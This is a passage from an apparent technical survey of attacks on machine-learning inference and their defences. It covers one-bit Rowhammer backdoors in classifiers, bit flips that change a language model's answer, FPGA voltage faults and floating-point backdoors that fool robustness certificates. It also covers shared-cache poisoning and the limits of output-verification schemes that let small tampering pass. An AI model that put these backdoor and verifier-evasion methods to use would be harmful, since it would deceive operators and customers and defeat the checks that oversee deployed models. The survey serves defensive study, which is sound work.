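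*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates OneFlip, an attack that flips one bit in an image classifier to create a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern in the image. The flip changes a weight in the last layer, where each class has its own weights and its logit is a weighted sum of the image's features.

The attacker chooses a feature and a class, and flips a lower exponent bit in the weight that connects them. This raises the weight to between 1 and 2, which is larger than the feature's weights for the other classes. Flipping the first exponent bit would make the weight so large that it would spoil the model's answers to normal images.

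In the paper's example, the weight increases from 0.75 to 1.5. A normal image gives the feature a value of about 0.1, so the flip adds only 0.075 to the logit. The attacker then uses a copy of the model to design a pattern that raises the feature to 10. With the flipped weight, the product is

10 × 1.5 = 15

which is usually enough to make the attacker's class win.

The table shows how often images with the pattern received the attacker's label, and how much accuracy the flip cost on normal images.

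| Images | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Success with pattern and flip | Success with pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

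The last column shows that the pattern has little effect without the flip, so the attack isn't simply an adversarial example. Every class in all four models had at least 27 weights with a suitable bit, which gives the attacker many to choose from. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports a similar success rate, 98.9% on average, for models with integer weights.

Li, Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and some normal images (1,024 in the experiments), and can run a program on the same machine. Someone must also send the model an image with the pattern, so the attack mainly suits an attacker who sends the image themselves, as with a hardware-triggered backdoor.

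The experiments used ordinary processors with standard DDR3 and DDR4 memory, not a GPU. The researchers consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models secret and an attacker may have difficulty getting a program onto the right machine. Secrecy doesn't protect open models, since anyone can download their weights.

Retraining the model after the attacker has copied it is only a partial defence. When the researchers retrained the models briefly and let the attacker also try neighbouring bits, the average success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. But the best combinations of bit and pattern still worked about 99% of the time. An attacker without the new weights would probably have to find one of these combinations by trial and error, flipping a real bit in memory for each attempt.

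### Changing the answer to an unaltered prompt

In the attack in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then looks for bit flips that make a language model give that answer to the question, with no pattern added to the input. In the paper's example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly.

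The attacker works on a copy of the model and measures how improbable the words of the wrong answer are under it. In each of up to 50 rounds, they use gradients to list 100 bits whose flips should make those words more likely. They rank these bits by how much each flip helps and how much it harms the answers to other questions, then flip the best one. Guo and colleagues report success with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models.

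This is the most direct way described so far to control a language model's answer to a victim's own prompt, but the attacker has to flip dozens of specific bits with Rowhammer. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that attackers can now flip one chosen bit quite precisely, but that flipping several at once remains very difficult. Even at GPUThor's rate, only about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 can flip. The attacker would have to get each chosen part of the model onto one of those cells without flipping other bits that would visibly damage the model.

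### Voltage faults on shared programmable chips

An attacker can also cause errors that disappear when the calculation ends. Researchers have shown this mostly on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange. Some companies use FPGAs to run neural networks efficiently, and researchers have proposed dividing one chip among several customers.

*Hacking the Fabric* (2024) explains that customers on the same FPGA often share its power supply, even if their circuits are separate. When one customer's circuit suddenly draws a lot of power, the voltage drops across the chip and signals travel more slowly. Suppose a multiplication normally takes 9 nanoseconds and the victim's circuit reads the result after 10. If the lower voltage makes signals 20% slower, the multiplication takes 10.8 nanoseconds, so the circuit reads the result too early and may pass on a wrong number.

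*DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to attack a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network ran on an inexpensive FPGA board as a stand-in for a cloud server. The attacker knew nothing about the model's weights and couldn't see its inputs or outputs. A sensor circuit measured small changes in voltage that revealed when each layer was running. These measurements are a side channel in the usual sense, and the attacker used them to time 10-nanosecond bursts of power consumption.

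The network's normal accuracy was 96.17%. Aiming 4,500 bursts at its second convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 14%, the largest drop in the experiment. The same number of bursts at random times lowered it much less. The attacker could choose which layer to disturb, but not which images the network would misclassify or which labels it would give them.

*Deep-Dup* (2020) used voltage drops to corrupt weights as they moved from memory to the chip. Some newer attacks happen while the provider is loading a customer's circuit. In *FLARE* (2025), a brief fault sends the circuit to a part of the chip that belongs to another customer. A monitor that looks for long voltage disturbances may miss such a short fault.

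Researchers also continue to use the shared power supply to steal data. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes how to reconstruct recognizable versions of a victim's input images. The experiment had only two customers, with the victim's calculations slowed and the power signal amplified, so a busy commercial chip would be a harder target. The FPGA results also don't transfer directly to most chatbots, because those run on GPUs, where customers can't build their own power-wasting circuits.

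### Error correction and its cost

Error correction is still worth turning on. It repairs the isolated flips that GPUHammer relied on and turns most other errors into crashes. In tests on the A6000, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. It also uses about 6.5% of the memory, which may matter more than the lost speed to an operator whose model barely fits on the GPU.

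The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, so an operator can watch for a sudden increase. According to the GPUThor paper, the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A stronger error-correcting code could repair more flips at once but would use more memory and bandwidth. Newer types of memory have error correction built into the chip, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. The researchers consider it more effective to count how often each row is used and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, but this requires new hardware.

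### Checking the weights

An operator can also check the weights in memory against a trusted copy or its checksum, a short number computed from the weights. A flipped bit changes the checksum even if it barely affects the model's accuracy, so this check would expose OneFlip's backdoor. The operator can then reload the model.

The main weakness of periodic checks is the time between them. If the operator checks every ten minutes, an attacker who flips a bit just after one check may have almost ten minutes to use the backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues note that more frequent checks use more processor time and memory bandwidth, but they give no figures. *LM-Fix* (2025) proposes a lighter method of detecting flips in language models and recovering from them.

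Checks on the weights also miss damage elsewhere. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker flipped a bit in the code that runs the model, and the attack evaded all defences known at the time. The altered library in GPUBreach would pass a weight check for the same reason. An operator would also have to check the code in GPU memory, with a program that the attacker hasn't been able to change.

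### Keeping tenants apart

Separating customers' memory prevents one customer from flipping another's bits. The partitions of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use different memory channels, and the company's confidential-computing mode reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar conclude that either arrangement would stop their attack on another customer's data. The main drawback is idle hardware, because customers can no longer share all of a GPU's memory and processing power as their needs change. The GPU papers don't measure how much hardware would sit idle, which would depend heavily on how busy each customer is.

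The GPU attacks described here all require the attacker to run their own code on the machine, whereas a typical chatbot customer only sends text. An operator who serves a model on its own GPUs, and runs nobody else's code there, avoids the conditions these attacks needed. Banning customers' programs isn't a complete guarantee, though, because researchers have caused bit flips on ordinary processors through a web page's JavaScript and over a network.

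## How these attacks compare with input-space adversarial examples

The best-studied way to make a neural network give a wrong answer is to alter its input. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the model would label it a cat. Researchers have worked on defences against this for over a decade, and some come with mathematical proofs. Most of these defences are much less effective against an attacker who changes the system instead of the input.

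### The two problems side by side

As before, x is the input, θ the weights and s the state of the system. The usual adversarial attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′, θ, s) ≠ argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x, θ, s)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration and ε is the largest size allowed. A side-channel attacker keeps x and looks for another state s′ such that

s′ ∈ S and argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x, θ, s′) ≠ argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x, θ, s)

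where S is the set of states that the attacker can bring about.

Because ε is a single number, researchers can compare defences by how large an alteration they withstand. S has no such scale, and might contain anything from a few ways of ordering a sum to every state that a flipped bit could leave the memory in. Attackers can also use gradients to find the best direction for altering pixels, because pixels can change gradually. System states mostly change in jumps, so attackers often have to search by trial and error.

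The two attacks also leave different evidence. An investigator can examine an altered photograph afterwards, but a side-channel attack may leave only an ordinary request in the log, and running that request again may give the correct answer.

The table compares the attacks under the conditions of the published experiments.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Access needed | Victim's input altered? | Small margin needed? | Reliability in tests | Control over the answer | Evidence |
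|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Sends the input | Weights or many trial requests | Yes | No | High without defences | Often a chosen label | Very large literature |
| Full expert buffers | Shares the batch | Most of the batch, its order, logits | No | Probably | High if the batch is fixed | Little | A few prompts on a modified model |
| Shared quantization scale | Shares the batch | One request in the batch | No | Yes | Low with ordinary neighbours | None shown | Small classifiers, no deliberate attack |
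| Shared normalization statistics | Shares the batch | Weights and the other images | No | No | High with enough images | A chosen label | Several studies, weaker with less access |
| Altered architecture | Supplies the model, shares the batch | A place in the right batch | No | No | Certain for copied outputs | The whole answer | Small language models |
| Server load | Runs programs on the GPU | Answers from many runs | No | Yes | Moderate | Second-ranked class | One study, mainly graph networks |
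| Chimera example | Sends the input | Weights and each library | Yes | Yes, created by the search | Low to very high | Partial | Image classifiers |
| Hardware-triggered backdoor | Supplies the model | Type of GPU | No | Yes, created in the model | High | A wrong label, not a chosen one | Three classifiers, five GPUs |
| Compiler backdoor | Supplies the model | Choice of compiler | Yes, by a trigger | No | High | A chosen label | Classifiers and small language models |
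| Prefix-cache collision | Another customer | The expected prompt | No | No | High if the attacker's request comes first | Instructions in the prompt | Laboratory attack on a repaired flaw |
| Semantic-cache poisoning | Another customer | A guess at the question | No | No | High | A chosen answer | Several studies, some on commercial caches |
| Memory bit flips | Runs programs on the machine | Weights, for a chosen answer | No, or by a trigger | No | High once the right bit flips | None to a chosen answer | Real hardware, but hard to target |
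| Voltage faults | Shares a programmable chip | Own circuits on the chip | No | Unclear | Moderate | None shown | Small networks |

An attacker usually needs a lot of access to control a network's output. Semantic-cache poisoning is the main exception, because an ordinary customer who can guess a question may be able to choose the answer someone else receives. When operators share these caches between customers, it is probably the most practical attack in the table.

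The attacks that work through rounding need a small margin because rounding changes the scores so little. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1, and the pixels average 0.5. An adversarial attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can move the same score by at most about 0.03 from its exact value, whatever the order of the additions.

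### Attacks that change both the input and the state

An attacker can also combine the two problems, as in a Chimera example, where an altered image gets different labels from different libraries.

An adversarial input near the decision boundary makes an attack through server load easier. In the graph-network tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, moving the inputs towards the boundary reduced the number of correct answers by 89, and adding the hostile workload reduced it by only another 13. An alteration ten times as strong reduced it by 112 without any workload. An attacker who can freely alter the input therefore has little reason to add the workload, unless a large alteration would attract attention.

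The one-bit memory backdoor depends much more on the combination, since neither the pattern nor the flipped bit does much alone.

### Defences that look at the input

Filters for suspicious inputs can't detect an attack in which the victim's input is ordinary. They might flag the attacker's own requests, such as the distorted images in the normalization attack, though those images passed the one filter that researchers tried. Defences that add noise to the input can stop Chimera examples, but they don't repair a wrong cache entry.

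Adversarial training is more likely to work against these attacks too, because it tends to move the decision boundary away from normal inputs, but it was only a partial defence against Chimera examples. Proofs are the strongest defences against adversarial examples, but they have their own problem with system state.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes one of the simplest kinds. A program first computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. It then checks whether

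margin at x > L × ε

If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the label is safe. If ε is 0.5, the margin could fall by 2.5, and the program issues no certificate. The label might still be safe, since L is usually an overestimate.

Most such proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it may still give a nearby input a different label even if the proof is correct.

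### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove an image robust or find a counterexample. First they darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Then they found the permitted alteration that brought the image closest to another label, and added tiny random changes until rounding in the deployed network changed the image's label.

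The researchers tried this on 64 images with each of five ways of computing the network's convolutions, on a CPU or a GPU. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. The researchers had adjusted each image to sit at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these results don't mean that a quarter of its ordinary certificates are false.

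Jia and Rinard warn that leaving some slack, for example by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and promising it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because an attacker who supplies the network can enlarge the rounding errors. They demonstrated this with CROWN, a more conservative verifier that had not certified any of the darkened handwritten digits. They built a network with a neuron that only just stays at zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified the network, but rounding switched the neuron on and changed the label.

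Murray found the same contrast between normally trained and tampered models when he tested a certifier whose code comes with a formal proof. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less. At the values of ε people use in practice, his search found none among the test images. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. The two steps cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.3 can come back as 0.3125.

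The altered model was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image with a different label. The same method produced 204 false certificates on a clothing classifier and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases. A certificate based on exact arithmetic therefore seems reasonably safe for a model that the operator trained, but not for one from an unknown source.

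### Networks that respond to their environment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks in which the execution environment itself is the trigger. The idea rests on sums whose result depends on how the machine computes them. In one of their examples, in 64-bit arithmetic,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A neuron that computes this sum outputs 0 or 1 depending on the order of the additions. A similar sum distinguishes number formats, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Later layers can use the neuron as a switch, so that the network behaves normally for one value and wrongly for the other. Unlike a hardware-triggered backdoor, the switch doesn't need an image with a small margin, so it could affect every input.

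In exact arithmetic the sum is always 1. If 1 is the harmless setting, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic checks only the harmless network. Szász and colleagues report that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such attacks. Methods with a soundness proof were vulnerable too, because the proof applies to the full-precision network and the customer gets answers from the deployed one.

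The researchers acknowledge that their backdoors are easy to spot, and a constant as large as 2⁵³ would look odd. But Jia and Rinard suggest that an attacker might disguise it by replacing it with several layers that each multiply by a modest factor, such as 10.

### What a sound proof would need

To rule out such networks, a verifier has to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score for

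every x′ within ε of x, and every state s that can occur in deployment

Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder to compute than the usual proof. It also requires implementation details that the model's file may not contain. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that formats such as ONNX don't specify these fully. The alternative is to write the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and verify that. Murray notes that this works only for small networks so far. The networks in Manino and colleagues' benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and existing tools solve few of its problems.

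Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to the simple check:

observed margin − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every input within ε of x. To compute these bounds, the program multiplies the magnitudes of the numbers being added by a factor that grows with the number of terms. The bound for each sum holds for any order of addition, but the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order.

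If ε is zero, an input passes the check as long as its margin exceeds the combined rounding errors. Such an input should keep its label regardless of the order in which the server does its sums, so the check could in principle test for vulnerability to load. Murray did not evaluate it for that purpose.

The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows how many test inputs it certified in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with the original check. For the last column, the program also ran each input in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding errors more tightly.

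| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters (62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters (47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

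The loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task, because the 62-class character model has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point. CIFAR-10 images, however, are much larger relative to the permitted change. Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. An older tool that also allows for rounding certified almost nothing on four of the five image models in its own 32-bit setting.

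These are still small, simple networks, and the result doesn't extend to the servers behind chatbots. Murray's method certified no inputs in the 16-bit format float16, and bfloat16, which many language models use, rounds even more coarsely. The theory also doesn't yet cover GPU kernels that merge operations or use special hardware. The program that issues the certificates hasn't been formally proved correct, although its results matched the verified certifier's wherever Murray could compare them.

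Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks to avoid the problem. If every product in a sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the total error stays below 0.005, rounding the total to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. On a shared server, the operator would also have to fix the quantization scale in advance, or a neighbour's request could change it.

### What a wide margin can't prevent

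A wide margin protects an answer only if the disturbance has a limit. That limit is usually tiny for rounding and larger for a shared quantization scale, though a margin can still help in the second case. In the experiments with ordinary neighbouring texts, no logit moved by more than 1.32, so a margin above 2.64 would have kept the answer unchanged. A deliberate attacker might cause larger shifts.

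No logit margin, however large, protects against a false match in a semantic cache or an architecture that replaces outputs, because the answer doesn't depend on the victim's own logits. After a prefix-cache collision, the model computes its output partly from someone else's text, so a robustness certificate for the victim's prompt doesn't apply.

A flipped bit changes the weights, so a robustness certificate for the original model no longer applies. Watching for narrow margins wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model with the one-bit backdoor can give the wrong answer with a wide margin.

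## What isolation, reproducibility and verification can guarantee on shared servers

Customers of a shared server may want a guarantee that nobody else can change their answers, that they can get the same answer again, or that someone independent can check it. A server can offer one of these guarantees without the others.

### Three separate guarantees

Write x for a customer's request and r for everyone else's requests, including their number and timing. Non-interference means that

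output(x, r) = output(x, r′) for all r and r′

Bit-identical reproducibility means that running the model on x again under stated conditions gives exactly the same output. Verifiability means that a third party can tell whether the promised model produced a given output.

A server can produce reproducible outputs without isolating customers from each other. Suppose it runs a model with Küchler and colleagues' "set" backdoor, using kernels that always add numbers in the same order. If the operator reruns the whole batch, the victim gets the attacker's answer again, bit for bit.

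Isolation does not guarantee reproducibility. A graph network that uses atomic additions may give different answers on different runs even on a machine with only one customer, where nobody else can interfere. Randomizing the order of a batch can hinder an attacker but also make reruns differ.

An auditor can verify an answer that never repeats exactly by accepting small differences between runs. But verifying the victim's answer wouldn't expose the "get" backdoor, because that backdoor leaves the answer correct. Outsiders also can't rerun a closed model, however reproducible and well isolated it is.

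Gond and colleagues point out that only some tasks, such as evaluations and audits, need reproducible answers. In their system, fast kernels generate the tokens, and a second pass checks them and rolls back any that don't match. This makes the answer reproducible, but a customer still has to trust that the provider ran the second pass.

### Checking an answer by running it again

The simplest way to verify an answer is to run the request again on a trusted machine. This takes less time than the original run because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel, as in prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. Cryptographic proofs would save the verifier from rerunning the model, but by one extrapolation, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter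 model would take weeks.

The verifier can't require an exact match if the two machines round differently. Most methods therefore use a tolerance, and they differ mainly in what they compare.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer for every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these activations and counts how many have a different exponent. The provider fails if more than 38 do, or if the mantissas differ too much.

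Honest runs across different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatches, while secretly adding instructions to the prompt caused at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing the same kind of measurements, so the result may be optimistic. They also warn that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are much harder to detect.

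Matching activations don't prove that the model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model and submit the resulting activations. A fault that affects only the choice of token, like the one in Anthropic's TPU software, could pass the check for the same reason. So could a flipped bit in the output layer's weights, because that layer comes after the activations that TOPLOC records.

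### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the tokens themselves. At temperatures above zero, many servers add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they get the same noise. The verifier then computes

gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the logits of two tokens are 5.0 and 4.8, and the seed adds 0.1 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the server should choose the second token. If the provider returned the first, the gap between the totals is 0.3. In an honest run, over 98% of tokens match exactly, so their gap is zero.

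The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the table shows the smallest number of tokens tested that separated faulty from honest runs almost perfectly (a score of at least 0.99 out of 1) with false alarms limited to 1%. It also shows this number for Activation-DiFR, a method from the same paper that uses compressed activations.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
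|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

Other ways of combining the gaps worked better for rare faults, and even the temperature change became detectable when the verifier used the same hardware as the provider.

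These methods are good at finding a fault that affects every answer. An attacker who changes one word in one customer's answer is much harder to catch, because honest runs also contain a few large discrepancies. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's sampling rules would have excluded about one token in 2,000 to 2,500. A verifier who treated every such token as evidence of tampering would constantly raise false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that with samples of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, Token-DiFR checks the sample as a whole and not each answer in it.

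Random audits are similarly limited because they need many more checks to catch tampering that affects few requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reports that auditing a request detects a secretly quantized model at least 1.3% of the time and a substituted model over 40% of the time. If the provider quantizes every request, about 350 audits give a 99% chance of catching it. If an attacker tampers with one request in a thousand, and each tampered request is as hard to detect as a quantized one, the same chance requires about 350,000 audits. The false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000 is an estimate, since the tests covered only thousands of requests.

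### Finding the step where two runs disagree

When a provider and a verifier disagree, they need a way to settle who is right without trusting either. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, designed a procedure that narrows the disagreement down to a single operation:

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the computation graph, along with a tolerance for each operation.
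2. The provider answers a request and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output.
3. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the request and open a dispute if the results differ by more than the tolerance.
4. The provider divides the graph into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose results are outside the tolerance. They repeat this until one operation remains.
5. A mathematical bound on rounding error, or a vote by a committee that reruns the operation, decides the dispute.

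Each round of a dispute split the graph in two, and disputes took 11 to 13 rounds for models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations. The challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. Without a dispute, the required settings slowed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 0.3%. None of the 1,000 honest runs raised a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.3%.

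The provider pays a deposit and loses part of it if caught cheating. If there are no false alarms, the penalty must be larger than

saving from cheating / probability of getting caught

If a cheaper model saves a provider one cent per request and the provider gets caught 5% of the time, the penalty must be more than 20 cents to deter cheating. The penalty does not deter another customer, who has paid no deposit. But the provider may lose money if that customer causes a large error, which gives the provider a reason to keep customers apart.

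*VeriLLM* (2025) also combines published fingerprints, a calibrated tolerance and a vote among verifiers. The reliability of such a vote depends on the verifiers, and *VeriLLM* allows a dispute to be escalated if someone suspects that they are corrupt.

### When a wrong answer falls within the tolerance

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) examines whether a malicious provider can hide a change within the tolerance. In many settings, the changes needed for an attack were about as small as the normal differences between two bfloat16 runs, so no threshold could catch the attacks without also flagging many honest runs. The researchers recommend at least 32-bit precision for verification. They think the attack would be difficult in practice, because the provider would rarely have time to compute the right change before the customer expects an answer.

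Yao and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 32-bit arithmetic. Their attacker was a provider who could adjust results throughout the model and used gradients to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Every attack failed when the tolerances were based on measured differences between GPUs, even after the researchers loosened them threefold. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3 succeeded when the researchers used the looser mathematical bound alone.

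The 0% success rate in these tests doesn't show that near-ties are safe, because the wrong answers started with much lower logits. Even in the easiest group on Qwen3, the average gap was about 18 logits, and the permitted changes narrowed it by an average of 0.77. In Yuan and colleagues' example from ordinary use, "know" and "have" were only about 0.12 logits apart, so a change of 0.77 would easily reverse their order.

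Verification can miss small changes. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explicitly treats any change within the calibrated error budget as noise rather than a detectable attack. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026), which studies models run across many volunteers' computers, reports that four recent checks failed to hold a malicious participant accountable for small changes.

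An attack through server load is even harder to detect. Another customer's requests can change the batch size and flip a near-tie between two outputs without any mistake by the provider. Verification can catch a damaged weight that shifts the scores substantially or an answer copied from someone else, but it would accept this result, because any reasonable tolerance is set to allow the differences that batch size causes.

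Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule for near-ties in advance, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. This helps when two tokens are almost tied, but machines can still disagree near the rule's cutoff. If the rule applies to gaps below 0.01, one machine may compute a gap of 0.0099 and apply it, while another computes 0.0101 and doesn't. Yao and colleagues did not test the rule against an attacker.

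A verifier can instead remove the tolerance for rounding differences by reproducing the GPU's arithmetic exactly. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the matrix units in several Nvidia GPUs add and round, then reproduced their results exactly on a CPU. When multiplying 16-bit numbers, for example, Ampere GPUs add a running total and eight products first, then the next eight, while the newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen at once. The simulation matched the GPU in all 100,000 random tests.

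This method has not yet been applied to a whole model, and attention needs further work. To replay an answer from a busy server, an auditor would presumably also need to know the batch size at every step. An exact match would then prove that the provider computed the answer correctly for those batch sizes, but someone could still have manipulated the batch sizes themselves.

### What trusted hardware proves

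Some processors support remote attestation, which gives customers evidence about the software the processor runs. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expect. In confidential computing, the hardware also encrypts a program's memory or restricts access to it, so the operator and other customers can't directly read or overwrite it.

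Attestation can expose a substituted program, and a substituted model if the fingerprint covers the weights. It doesn't show that the approved program prevents one user's inputs from affecting another's outputs. The fingerprint still matches if the program computes one quantization scale for the whole batch, or returns cached answers to similar questions from other customers. It also matches if someone has approved a graph with a backdoor. A fingerprint taken at start-up doesn't reveal a bit that flips later.

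An operator could use a data-flow check to prove that a graph doesn't mix requests, then use attestation to show that the server runs that graph. This would still leave gaps that the data-flow check doesn't cover, such as the cache and the compiler.

Yao and colleagues object that attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and that trusted hardware has its own side channels and can slow the model down. They are promoting an alternative, but the first objection applies to any scheme that relies on the manufacturer's key as evidence.

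### Shared, partitioned and dedicated service

Customers can avoid many of these problems by sharing less. The table compares three common arrangements, assuming that each customer of a partitioned or dedicated service runs a separate copy of the serving program.

| Service | What other customers may share | What can still change an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model server | Batch, cache, processor and memory | Any of the paths between customers that the operator hasn't closed |
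| Partition of a GPU | The chip, but not the partition's memory channels | Possibly load on the rest of the chip, which researchers haven't tested across partitions |
| Dedicated machine | Nothing on that machine | The customer's own traffic and programs |

Neither a partition nor a dedicated machine protects against a backdoor in the model itself. Möller and colleagues built backdoors that distinguished a partition of an A100 from the whole GPU, so moving a model between the two can trigger such a backdoor. A company that uses a rented dedicated machine to serve its own customers also has to isolate those customers from one another.

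A provider may use "dedicated" to describe only the GPU, so it is worth checking the documentation or asking whether requests still pass through a shared cache. Customers can also ask whether batches mix customers, whether quantization scales are per token, which number formats and GPU types the provider uses, and whether it offers a batch-invariant mode. A general promise about quality, like Anthropic's, doesn't cover these details.

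### What a customer can test from outside

With an open model, a customer can run their own copy and compare its answers with the provider's. At temperature zero there is no random seed to share, so this works without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison for five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each.

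Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of these three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference, so a large difference isn't evidence of dishonesty. A dishonest provider could also keep the difference small by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

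Customers have less information for checking a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checks need internal data that hosted services don't provide, and that checks based only on the output's style or behaviour are often easy to evade.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many test questions a customer needs to detect that a provider sometimes substitutes another model:

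number of questions = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If the provider substitutes 10% of requests, one substituted answer in five is recognizable, and the customer accepts a 5% risk, the test takes about 150 questions. In practice q varies widely. Whether the researchers could detect a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights depended on the model and the questions.

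Tests run by customers can reveal that a provider runs a different model from the one it advertises, but they reveal little about whether other customers affect the outputs. Someone with two accounts could ask similar questions with different correct answers and see whether a shared cache returns one question's answer to the other. Repeating a prompt at busy and quiet times shows how much the answer varies, but not why. No number of such tests can prove that other customers have no effect, because the customer can't choose whose requests are in the same batch.

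For an important yes-or-no decision, the probabilities of the two answers may be the most useful information, if the provider returns them. Nearly equal probabilities are a good reason to run the request again elsewhere or ask a person to decide.
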